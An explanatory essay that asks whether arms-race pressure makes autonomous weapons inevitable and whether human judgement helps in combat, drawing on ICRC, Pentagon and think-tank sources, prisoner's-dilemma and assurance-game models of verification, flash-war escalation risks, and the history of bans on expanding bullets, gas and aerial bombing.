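# Do arms races make autonomous weapons inevitable, and does human judgement help in combat?

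## The two claims and the terms they use

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used limited kinds for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. Since 2014, governments have discussed whether to ban or restrict such weapons, mostly under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty whose members decide by consensus.

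Two claims recur in that debate, often from the same people. The first is that war is becoming too fast for humans, so any state that keeps them in the decision to attack will lose, and no ban can hold. The second is that people under fire judge badly, so removing them does little harm or even helps. Opponents of autonomous weapons deny both. The claims need different evidence, because the first predicts what states will do and the second concerns what then happens to targets, soldiers and bystanders.

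### The case for each claim

*Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, gives three reasons why armed forces might want autonomous weapons. The most familiar is speed, since a volley of rockets can arrive faster than a crew can respond. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defences that could fire on their own under human supervision. The second reason is jamming, since an unmanned vehicle that has lost its radio link must either stop hunting moving targets or choose them itself. The third is fear that a rival will develop the weapons first, which could drive an arms race even if nobody has yet shown that they are worth having.

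That fear drives an arms race, in which each side's weapons give the other a reason to acquire more. This can happen even if no state is aggressive. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. A ban might stop the race, but it would need verification, a way for the parties to tell whether others are keeping it. Software makes verification harder. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and an inspector who counts launchers can't tell which mode a crew will choose in wartime.

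Both sides of the debate agree that there is an arms race. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, also thinks a race is speeding up the spread of autonomous weapons, and its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* treats this as a reason to negotiate new rules soon.

Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command put the claim about judgement bluntly in 2005. "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders," he said of military machines, and he expected them to do a better job than humans. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), which quotes him, adds that machines may be more transparent about their actions. It cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent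 person. The strongest version of the claim requires only that machines make fewer or less serious mistakes than tired, frightened people in the same situation.

Opponents reply that the law of war requires human judgement rather than steadiness. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that each of these duties presupposes human judgement of the particular circumstances. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon that has learned to recognise the bus may be unable to detect that change.

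### How the claims connect

If people improve results, a state loses that benefit by removing them, so it is under less pressure to automate and can more easily keep to a limit. If people worsen results, a state that holds back fights less well and perhaps kills more civilians too. To that extent, the claim about judgement supports the claim about competition.

If human judgement adds nothing in combat, though, the arms race is beside the point. A state that removes people because machines do the job better is buying a better weapon, and it would do so even without a rival. A state is *forced* to automate only if it would rather keep people in the decision but fears that doing so would leave it behind a rival, and it would normally want to keep them because they contribute something.

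Neither claim entails the other. A ban on autonomous weapons might hold even if people are poor judges in combat, because rivals may each prefer an opponent whose weapons need a human order to fire. Autonomous weapons might also replace people with excellent judgement, if a sound decision takes four seconds and the missile arrives in three.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on two verbs, "select" and "engage" (attack). As the ICRC describes it, a person activates the weapon, and its sensors then trigger a strike when something matches a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when, or where. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC includes mines and some loitering munitions, which circle over an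 area until they find a target. The American directive excludes mines. Scharre and Horowitz thought in 2015 that any definition that covered large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong, because the worry was about future ones.

A weapon can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, sorts military autonomy into categories that include mobility, targeting and intelligence. Scharre and Horowitz divide a single attack into finding, tracking, identifying and selecting a target, timing the shot, homing in and detonating. A homing missile steers itself towards a target that a person chose. Terminal guidance software similarly steers a drone or missile through the last part of its flight, usually to a target that a person has chosen. Jeffrey Caton,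 in a paper on American policy for these weapons, argues that a system's autonomy also varies with the mission and context.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends partly on what counts as a person selecting the target. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's definitions, an operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, and the weapon that attacks it is semi-autonomous. If the operator specifies only a model of tank and the weapon searches for tanks of that model, the weapon is autonomous. The CCW's group of governmental experts has moved towards the same distinction. Under its draft text on lethal autonomous weapons systems, the *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a weapon can still meet the definition when a human has set the target's parameters. In a United Nations transcript of the group's September 2026 session, that reading extends to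 cases where the weapon picks from a whole class of targets.

### Where the person stands

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) popularised a vocabulary of loops.

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each attack. The remotely piloted drones of the 2010s are the standard case, with a human pilot in control of every use of a weapon.
- **On the loop:** a person watches and can stop the weapon. Close-in weapon systems, the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, normally work this way.
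- **Out of the loop:** no person can intervene in time. The Israeli Harpy fits. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026): it flies to a designated area without prior intelligence on any target's position, circles, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of hostile air defences, and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent, it aborts.

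Sources disagree about the boundary between "on the loop" and "out of the loop". The ICRC describes close-in weapons as human-supervised because the operator can cancel or suspend an attack. *Warfare* places the US Navy's Phalanx, a weapon of this type, out of the loop because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to matter. Both descriptions can fit the same gun, since a supervisor who sees it tracking a friendly aircraft for half a minute is on the loop but would be out of it if the whole engagement lasted two seconds.

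Decision-support systems propose or rank targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. Because the person makes the final selection, the ICRC leaves these systems outside its definition of autonomous weapons. This legal line is fairly clear, but it is a poor guide to how much thinking the person does. An operator may show automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong or failing to act because the machine gave no alert, or algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice that is right. Someone who approves a list of targets at a glance is formally in the loop but may contribute less judgement than the engineer who set a Harpy's matching threshold.

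### The decision cycle

The argument from speed depends on the decision cycle, the time from detecting something to acting on it. Military writers often divide it into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and call it the OODA loop. The side with the longer cycle risks responding to a situation that has already changed. For attacks on targets that appear unexpectedly, Sari divides the process into more steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Human approval comes just before "engage". He considers it self-defeating to build a weapon that selects its own target but then waits for an operator's approval, because the wait slows the cycle.

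How much human approval slows the cycle depends on how long the other steps take. Approval may use up all the available time against a rocket already in flight, but a minute of thought may make no difference against a ship that a crew has followed since morning. The argument from jamming is also limited, because a poor connection can still carry a yes or a no. According to CNAS's 2015 presentation, authorising a strike on a newly found target takes about as much bandwidth as a 1990s dial-up modem provided. The choice between letting the machine select the target and letting the target go arises only when the connection is lost completely.

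### Bans and regulation

A ban forbids a class of weapon or use, while regulation permits it under conditions. Many current proposals combine the two. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of operation, and on use where civilians are present, as well as a supervisor who can switch the weapon off. Human Rights Watch called in 2012 for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. By November 2026 it was calling, jointly with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, for a treaty that would prohibit certain systems and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). That month, CCW members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but did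 not settle whether it would be binding, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

An argument that no state would give up automatic missile defence therefore doesn't address most of what is being proposed. Its proponents would have to show that states will also refuse, or break, a rule against weapons that seek out and attack people.

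### Four meanings of "inevitable"

The word covers predictions of very different strength:

- **The weapons will be built.** On the ICRC's definition they already exist. On a definition confined to more advanced future systems, the question was still open when Scharre and Horowitz wrote.
- **States will use them widely.** The ICRC describes typical use so far as narrow: against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and almost always under supervision. It also sees those constraints loosening.
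- **All limits on them will fail.** A single lasting limit, on targets or on places, would refute this.
- **No person will remain in any decision.** Even the Harpy is far from this. People decided that hostile radars were lawful targets, compiled the signature library and fixed the confidence that a match requires, and someone still launches it.

Evidence that armies are building autonomous weapons does not show that people will disappear from war altogether, though it is often cited as if it did. The questions worth debating are how widely states will use these weapons and whether any limits on them will last.

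### Four meanings of "helps"

A person involved in the decision might help their side hit more targets, reduce its own losses, reduce harm to civilians, or make unintended escalation less likely. A side's own losses include those from friendly fire, which is a mistaken attack on its own or allied forces.

These goods can conflict. An operator who waits to be certain spares some civilians and lets some targets escape. The U.S. Department of Defense openly accepts this trade-off. In its directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean never engaging. Weapons that endanger few civilians can also risk escalation. CNAS's presentation gives the example of autonomous weapons under the sea or in space, which could be quite troubling for stability between powers. It compares the risk to the events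 of 6 May 2010, when an automated trade interacted with high-speed trading programs and the American stock market lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. Rival weapons that react to one another at such speeds might start a "flash war". A person can prevent that only if they have time to interrupt, however accurate their targeting is.

How far the value of human judgement restrains an arms race depends on which outcomes it improves. A state trying to win cares directly about hitting its targets and limiting its own losses, so if human judgement improves those, competition itself favours keeping people involved. Harm to civilians falls largely on others, and a hard-pressed government may discount it. Escalation threatens both sides, so it is the most likely basis for an agreement between enemies.

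### What each kind of evidence can test

Theory can show under what conditions competition forces states to automate, but not whether those conditions hold. The history of weapons bans tests the claim that no ban can last, although earlier weapons differed in how useful they were and how easily inspectors could find them. Government conduct shows which limits states accept in peacetime. War games and surveys can isolate how people respond to a rival's machines, but the participants' decisions don't put a real country at risk.

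Experiments on human judgement can compare the errors people make with and without machine advice, but usually without mortal danger. Accident reports describe in detail failures that happened in real danger, but they cannot give an error rate, because an attack that an operator quietly called off seldom produces a report. Current wars are the closest thing to a test of both claims together, but public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a given attack, as the Turkish news outlet Anews pointed out after the November 2026 conference.

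## When competition forces states to automate, in theory

According to the argument that competition will force states to automate, the side that acts faster has an advantage in combat, and people are the slowest part of a modern weapon system. A rival may therefore remove people from the decision to attack. A state that keeps them will then lose, so every state has to follow, including those that would have preferred to leave a person in charge.

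Robert Work, then the U.S. deputy defense secretary, gave a well-known version of this argument in March 2016. He said the United States would not give machines the authority to kill, and would let them act alone only where events move faster than humans can react, such as in cyber and electronic warfare. But it might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines", and would then have to decide how to compete. *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer 2016) quotes these remarks, along with Work's admission that the Pentagon had not fully figured the problem out. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer 2017) reports him as saying that the race for speed will inexorably end with machines holding lethal authority. The words it then quotes are more tentative, because Work raised a possibility and did not say what the United States would do about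 it.

He himself preferred machines that help people. According to Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he told an audience that May to think of Iron Man, where the machine makes a human more powerful and the human stays in control. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, however, warned that the United States might hobble itself by insisting on human control if its adversaries did not, Breaking Defense reported in 2016. He reasoned partly that an enemy who worries less about killing civilians can decide more quickly. On this reasoning, people are slow because they are being careful, so a state that removes them to save time also loses some of that care.

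The U.S. Congressional Research Service made a similar prediction in 2018. According to Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, the service called it "possible if not likely" that the American military would feel compelled to build fully autonomous weapons if enemy systems made it impractical to keep a human in the loop.

Rivals may also have reasons to automate that have little to do with speed. The Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat* reports Work's suspicion that authoritarian governments would find autonomous weapons attractive because they help to consolidate control. If he was right, such a government might remove people from the decision even where they don't slow it down. Cost is another reason. Klare describes naval analysts who think hundreds of robotic vessels might be available for the price of one modern destroyer. A navy that buys them for that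 reason is choosing to save money, without being forced to automate.

### How much time a person costs

Whether people are too slow depends on how much time there is, and for some attacks a rough calculation is enough to settle it.

The curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until the missile is close. The maximum detection distance in kilometres is about 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's height and the missile's height in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile 5 metres above it, the distance is about 28 km. A missile flying at 1 km per second, roughly three times the speed of sound, covers that in about 28 seconds. At 0.3 km per second, a little below the speed of sound, it takes about 90 seconds.

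The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding, because the interceptor needs some of it to reach the missile. Suppose the interceptor also travels at 1 km per second. If the crew takes 10 seconds to notice the missile, judge it hostile and fire, the two meet 9 km from the ship. If the crew takes 20 seconds, they meet at 4 km, which leaves much less room for a second shot. A well-drilled crew might manage this against one missile, but probably not against six from different directions.

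At shorter ranges, a crew has no time to decide how to respond. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres at 300 metres per second hits in a third of a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, a task that requires no judgement.

Armed forces have dealt with this by letting some weapons fire on their own. Sauer says the Phalanx ship gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets and shells, can act alone because human decisions would come too late. BAKS, the German government's academy for security policy, says the same of the Patriot air defence system, which can select and engage targets on its own. Active protection systems on armoured vehicles, which shoot at incoming rockets and missiles, have to work this way too.

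People still make a decision in these cases, but earlier. A commander chooses when to switch on the automatic mode, and the weapon then acts within limits set by engineers and officers. This works tolerably well because the job is narrow. Altmann and Sauer point out that these defences sit on ships, trailers or fixed sites, aim at objects rather than people, and repeat the same programmed actions in fairly orderly surroundings. An object flying straight at a warship at three times the speed of sound is also unlikely to be civilian.

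A planned strike leaves more time for human approval. If four hours pass between finding a bridge and attacking it, a minute for approval lengthens the process by about 0.4%, and the bridge will still be there. Even in the missile example, only the defenders are short of time. They have 28 seconds, while the people who launched the missile may have had hours. The speed argument is therefore strongest for defence against weapons already in flight, and much weaker for the decision to start an attack, which is where most of the controversy lies.

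Between these extremes are fights in which both sides move quickly, such as air combat, or a hunt for a missile launcher that fires and drives away. Altmann and Sauer separate two sources of delay. A radio link can add up to a few seconds, and human deliberation can add a few minutes. They expect many future situations to allow neither, above all when swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with one another, fight other swarms. They quote Paul Scharre, who had suggested that victory in such combat may depend on having the best algorithms rather than the best aircraft. This is plausible, though in 2017 it was a forecast about weapons that nobody had yet used in that way. (Cutting the radio link also protects a weapon from jamming, which is a separate pressure to automate.)

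A state whose rival has faster weapons needs a way to stop them, but it doesn't necessarily have to copy them. An automatic gun that shoots only at drones might be enough. Altmann and Sauer list microwaves, lasers, radio jammers, nets and trained hunting birds as possible defences. They also note that armed forces are developing swarms to overwhelm such defences, so a state that relies on defence alone could be left without enough protection. Even so, those who argue that a state must remove people from the same decisions as its rival need to explain why, and they often don't.

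### The game in one round

If autonomous weapons do give their owners an advantage, analysts usually model the choice of whether to adopt them as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Two states each choose whether to arm, which means fielding weapons that attack without human approval, or to restrain themselves. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs T, R, P and S. A state gets T = 4 if it arms alone, R = 3 if both restrain themselves, P = 1 if both arm and S = 0 if it restrains itself alone. The numbers are invented, and in a single round only their order matters. Each cell below lists State A's payoff first and State B's second.

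| | State B restrains | State B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State B restrains, State A gets 4 by arming and 3 by restraining. If State B arms, State A gets 1 by arming and 0 by restraining. State A therefore does better by arming whatever State B does, and the same holds for State B. Both arm and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they restrained. A promise to restrain doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

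The ranking assumes that a world in which both sides arm is worse for both. A drafter of a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons gave one reason to think so that year in Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*, arguing that arms races make disputes between the competitors more likely to arise and more likely to escalate.

The same article stresses that states fear relative losses. This fear makes an agreement harder to reach. If each government cared only about its lead over the other, its payoff in each cell would be its own number minus the other's. Arming alone would be worth 4, restraining alone −4, and the other two outcomes 0. Mutual restraint would then be no better than mutual arming, so the two sides would have nothing to bargain over. An agreement is possible only because some losses, such as an accidental war, hurt both sides in absolute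 terms.

### Repeated play and the chance of catching a cheat

States watch each other and make this choice repeatedly over decades, so a state that cheats today may be punished for it later. Suppose the two states play the game over many rounds and agree that both will restrain themselves, and that either will arm permanently if it catches the other cheating.

The discount factor, d, is how much a state values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. With d = 0.9, a payoff in the next round is worth 90% of the same payoff now. The chance in each round that the victim catches a cheating state is q.

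A state that restrains for ever gets R each time, which adds up to R/(1−d), or 30 with the numbers above. A state that cheats gets T straight away. With probability q its rival then catches it, and it receives P in every later round. Otherwise it goes on cheating and faces the same prospect again. If V is the total value of cheating, then

V = T + d·[q·P/(1−d) + (1−q)·V].

Restraint holds if R/(1−d) is at least as large as V. Rearranging gives

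d·q·(R−P) ≥ (1−d)·(T−R).

The left side grows with the chance of detection and how much a state loses when the agreement collapses. The right side grows with the state's temptation to cheat and its impatience.

With d = 0.9 and the original payoffs, q has to be only about 0.06. A cheat would then escape detection for 18 rounds on average and would still gain nothing by cheating. If arming alone is worth far more, say T = 10, q has to be about 0.39, which means detection within two or three rounds on average. The amount of verification a treaty needs depends heavily on how decisive the weapons are. People who say a ban is unverifiable and people who say verification need not be perfect may be assuming different values of T.

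Impatience matters at least as much. With d = 0.5 and T = 4, q has to be 0.5. With d = 0.5 and T = 10, q would have to be 3.5, but a probability can't exceed 1, so even perfect detection would fail. A government might discount the future that steeply if it expected war within the year, or if it thought one surprise attack could settle the contest. Altmann and Sauer worry about surprise attacks by swarms, which put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, could be cheap, and can strike from many directions at once. They think this combination gives states a strong incentive to attack first.

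For autonomous weapons, q may be close to zero in peacetime, since inspectors can't tell from outside which mode a weapon will use. Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban, concede that no state would let inspectors read the software, and that a state which did could change the software back minutes after they left.

To solve this, they propose checking afterwards how a weapon was used. Each weapon would carry a recorder, which they call a "glass box" because its workings would be open to all parties. The state would keep the full record of what the sensors detected and what the operator ordered. The box would store only the time of the attack and a hash, a short code computed from the record. If anyone altered the record, it would no longer match the hash. After a suspicious attack, other parties could demand the record and check it against the hash.

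This might raise q considerably, but only once someone has used the weapon. A government could prepare to cheat for years, with no suspicious attack to investigate, and then switch its whole force over in the first hour of a war. It could also refuse to hand over the record, or keep a second stock of weapons without boxes. Judging how well verification has worked for other weapons requires historical evidence, which the formula doesn't provide.

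The formula also assumes that nobody makes a false accusation. If a state that keeps the agreement still faces a 5% risk in each round that its rival wrongly accuses it and arms permanently, keeping the agreement is worth less. With d = 0.9 and T = 4, the required q then rises from 0.06 to 0.13. Permanent retaliation is also a strong assumption. It punishes cheating as heavily as possible, but it also means that a single mistake starts an endless arms race. Real governments would probably forgive at some point, and a state that knew this would be less deterred from cheating.

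The two-player assumption may be the least realistic. Altmann and Sauer use a count in which the number of countries with armed drones rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016. They expect autonomy to spread more easily than nuclear weapons did, because it depends mostly on software, which people can copy or steal. Two states that trust each other completely might still both arm because of a third.

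### When arming alone is the worse choice

The argument so far relies on the assumption that a state does best when it arms and its rival does not. This may be false for a weapon that its own commander cannot predict. Such a weapon might attack friendly troops, hit a hospital and drive away the state's allies, or start a fight that nobody ordered.

If T falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, R, at 3, is now greater than T. A state whose rival shows restraint therefore does better by showing restraint too. Neither side gains by leaving the agreement, so mutual restraint is stable even in a single round, without inspectors or threats.

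Mutual arming is also stable, because a state facing an armed rival gets 1 by arming and 0 by restraining. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side needs assurance that the other will restrain. If p is the probability that the rival restrains, then restraint is worth 3p to a state and arming is worth 2p + (1−p), or p + 1. Restraint is better when p is above one half. Inspections are still useful, but mainly for reassurance, since neither state wants to cheat unless it expects the other to. In the prisoner's dilemma, they have to deter a government that wants to cheat.

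There is decent evidence that armed forces value predictability. Work told Breaking Defense (2017) that the Pentagon's slow testing procedures were part of the answer, because testing is how "you convince yourself that the machines will do exactly what you expect". Sauer notes that the risk of friendly fire at machine speed gives armed forces a reason to keep a person in the chain as a fail-safe. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who has campaigned for a ban since the 1980s, recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that the American military resisted autonomous weapons for years over concerns about their legality, controllability and danger to its own side. It cancelled or phased out several, including a small cruise missile that would have circled over a battlefield looking for tanks or people. Gubrud also cites a 2013 poll in which Americans opposed autonomous weapons by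 two to one, with military personnel among the most opposed.

Michael Horowitz makes the same point about nuclear forces in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He writes that militaries want their systems to work and that leaders dislike limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate. Many predictions of disaster assume that militaries and leaders will ignore these preferences.

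None of this shows that R is greater than T for autonomous weapons in general. A gun that shoots only at incoming missiles is fairly predictable, and a navy gains by having one whatever its rivals do. A missile that hunts warships across open ocean is harder to judge, but there are few civilians to confuse it, so the prisoner's dilemma may well fit. The assurance game seems to better describe weapons that look for people or vehicles in a town, or that operate close to another country's nuclear forces. These are judgements, since nobody has measured the payoffs.

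The payoffs can also change. Each year of testing makes a weapon more predictable, which raises T and can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma without anyone noticing. Governments' beliefs about the payoffs matter too, perhaps more than the payoffs themselves. Horowitz describes how people first overrate a new technology and later, once it has improved, may underrate it. In the early "hype period", a government might arm because it thinks T is 4 when it is really 2, and so race for a weapon it would be better off without.

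The two sides don't need to have the same payoffs, either. Kendall's adversary cares less about civilian deaths, so its T may still be 4 when its more careful rival's T is 2. In a single round, the careless state arms whatever its rival does. The careful state knows this and arms too, because arming gives it 1 rather than 0. This is the strongest form of Work's worry, since one reckless state is enough to make both arm.

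But that conclusion depends on P being greater than S, meaning that a state facing autonomous weapons does better with its own than without. Suppose two autonomous forces facing each other could start a war by accident, and this risk lowers P to −1. A state whose rival has armed then gets 0 by holding back and −1 by arming too. It loses something either way, but it no longer has a reason to arm in response.

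Horowitz argues that the more confident a nuclear power is that it could still retaliate after being attacked, the less likely it is to automate in dangerous ways. In the game, a secure deterrent raises S, because a slower army is not a fatal weakness for a country that can still strike back. But a government that fears it could lose a conventional war before its leaders have time to think may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning, or give local commanders the authority to fire them. Drones that can track submarines or mobile launchers would add to that fear even if they never fired.

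Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained weapon autonomy outweigh the military benefits. If that were true for each state separately, R would be greater than T and a ban would need little enforcement. But many of those risks fall on everyone, while a government keeps the whole military benefit of its own weapons, so it may judge that the benefit outweighs its share of the risk. In 2016 Sauer called a verifiable ban the best outcome for all as long as nobody possessed the weapons. This means that R is greater than P, which is also true in the prisoner's dilemma, where it isn't enough to stop anyone from arming.

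### How fast weapons could start a war

The risk that might push P below S comes from how automatic systems react to one another. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which introduces a talk on autonomous weapons and deterrence, singles out these weapons' greater speed and the reduced human control over battlefield choices. The danger is largest when the two are combined, because people have time to notice a slow machine's mistake, and a fast machine may do limited damage if a person can halt it.

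Altmann and Sauer imagine a crisis in which two hostile swarms patrol close to each other. An attack could destroy a swarm within moments, so its software has to react to the first sign of one in a split second. One side's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, and its swarm dodges or fires. The other side's software detects the sudden move or the real shot and responds. Each program has done what its designers intended, and the two countries may be at war before either government has had time to respond.

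More testing would help only to a limited extent, because the outcome depends on how the two sides' programs interact. Each side can test its own software, but it can't test that interaction without access to the enemy's code.

Two programs that each follow a sensible rule can produce absurd results when they interact. Suppose that one bookseller's software always sets its price 1% below a competitor's, while the competitor's software always sets its price 25% above the first bookseller's. Together, the two rules raise both prices by about 24% every round. Something like this happened on Amazon in April 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million, as Altmann and Sauer recount. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in. Two weapons that each answered an attack with slightly more force than they had received would escalate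 in the same way, but faster and with worse results.

Writers on this subject most often draw a comparison with the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. Automatic "circuit breakers", which the monitoring authorities had set up in advance, helped end the crash by suspending high-speed trading before the losses could spread further. Altmann and Sauer add that the safeguards have improved since then, that people still argue over whether they are sufficient, and that smaller crashes and interventions occur daily.

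The crash is good evidence that automated systems under competitive pressure can produce an outcome that none of their owners wanted. It is much weaker evidence about how such an episode would end in war. The rival traders used the same exchange, under the same rules, and the exchange could stop all of them at once. In war, no shared authority can stop both sides' swarms, and a state that stops only its own swarm leaves it exposed to an opponent that may still be firing.

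War also differs from trading in ways that make a runaway less likely. Missiles and drones take time to fly, swarms run out of ammunition, and an algorithm can fire only the weapons connected to it. Physical combat will never be as fast as an electronic market, but the decision to start it could be. Once people have died, a government may find it hard to dismiss the episode as a software fault.

During the Cold War, delay helped keep false alarms from escalating into war. Altmann and Sauer recall that American and Soviet warning systems several times reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening. Ballistic missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers several hours, which gave people time to check again and conclude that the alarm was false. Two swarms a few kilometres apart would leave no time for such checks.

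Scharre has proposed that, as a partial substitute, states negotiate "rules of the road" for autonomous systems and keep people in their battle networks as fail-safes. Gubrud doubts this would work, because people would find it hard to stay calm while their machines reported an attack, and by the time they identified a false alarm the weapons might already be fighting. He adds that states unable to agree on a simple ban are unlikely to agree on a complicated set of rules.

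His point about timing is serious, at least for swarms at close range, but his point about negotiation is less convincing. A ban requires a government to give up a whole class of weapon, while a rule that keeps swarms a certain distance apart requires it to give up very little and protects both sides from a war that neither wants. Horowitz suggests an agreement on autonomous incidents, based on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, that would create a forum for sharing information about deployments of autonomous systems.

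Altmann and Sauer consider a stronger version, in which the leading powers would limit or forbid encounters between swarms and rule out nuclear weapons as targets. They reject it because they think no state that has these weapons would accept losing so much military capability. This is an odd objection from supporters of a complete ban, which would take more capability from the same states. They could reply that a ban agreed early takes away only weapons that nobody yet depends on, but that reply gets weaker each year that states keep building them.

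Keeping opposing drones apart would restore some of the time lost to speed. If two swarms that fly at 50 metres per second have to stay 30 km apart, they would take five minutes to meet even if they headed straight for each other. That is long enough for a telephone call between the two sides, which could prevent a clash if someone on each side has the authority to call the drones back.

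## What past weapons bans show

Governments have been banning weapons for centuries, and some of the bans have lasted. Armies have mostly kept to a ban on expanding bullets since 1899, so it is false that no ban can hold. But it might be true that bans last only on weapons nobody much wants. Testing this means looking at what each ban covered, how useful the weapon was, whether other states could see a breach, and what happened in war. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists dozens of attempted bans, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty of 2008, and assesses how each one fared.

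### Bullets, balloons and gas

In 1899, governments meeting in The Hague adopted declarations against three new weapons. They forbade expanding bullets, shells that spread asphyxiating gas and, for five years, projectiles dropped from balloons.

The ban on expanding bullets worked, although the bullets are useful. They spread open inside the body, so they stop a person more reliably than ordinary bullets and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander, which is why police forces use them. No inspectors enforce the ban, but anyone who captures enemy ammunition can see whether it is the banned kind. The United States never signed and has used expanding bullets in hostage rescues and counterterrorism, but not for general use. Armies probably find the ban easy to keep because an ordinary bullet also puts most soldiers it hits out of action.

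States renewed the balloon ban in 1907 and added a rule against bombarding undefended towns by any means. A month after the First World War began, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. Everyone could see the breach, but that did not prevent more bombing. Early raids did little military damage but frightened people, and soon both sides were bombing each other's cities.

Nobody knew in 1914 how useful gas would be. French troops tried tear gas grenades that August and gave them up as useless. In October, Germany fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops, with no effect. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian troops, but the gas liquefied in the cold. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine, which killed or injured 6,000 French troops. Germany argued that the 1899 declaration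 covered only projectiles, which excluded the canisters but not the shells it had already fired.

Britain retaliated with chlorine within months. By the end of the war, armies had fired 66 million gas shells, and gas had killed about 90,000 people, roughly one for every 730 shells and less than 1% of the war's dead. Germany had hurried partly because it feared that France would have gas weapons first, and mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have added to that fear. The same kind of fear could drive a race for autonomous weapons.

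The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons. It set up no inspections, and many states declared that they would stop observing it if an enemy used gas first. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, yet they hardly used it on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint only partly to the treaty. By then, governments knew that using gas would bring retaliation in kind without changing the outcome much. Even when Britain planned for a German invasion, it expected explosives to work better than gas against troops on the beaches.

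Restraint failed where the victims couldn't retaliate with the same weapons. Japan used gas against China, and Germany used it to murder people in the Holocaust. Iraq and Iran both used chemical weapons in their war in the 1980s. Syria used them before and after it joined the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's inspectors had overseen the destruction of 99% of declared stockpiles worldwide by 2022.

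### Bombers and submarines

The states that refrained from using gas in the Second World War also tried to refrain from bombing cities, but failed. When the war began, Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city was defended. Poland could do little to retaliate. Britain and Germany were more careful with each other, and for almost a year both officially attacked only military targets, although British bombing was too inaccurate for this policy to make much difference.

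On the night of 24 August 1940, several German bombers got lost and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler promised to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz followed. According to Scharre and Lamberth, each side believed it was retaliating, and neither had suddenly decided that escalation was in its interest.

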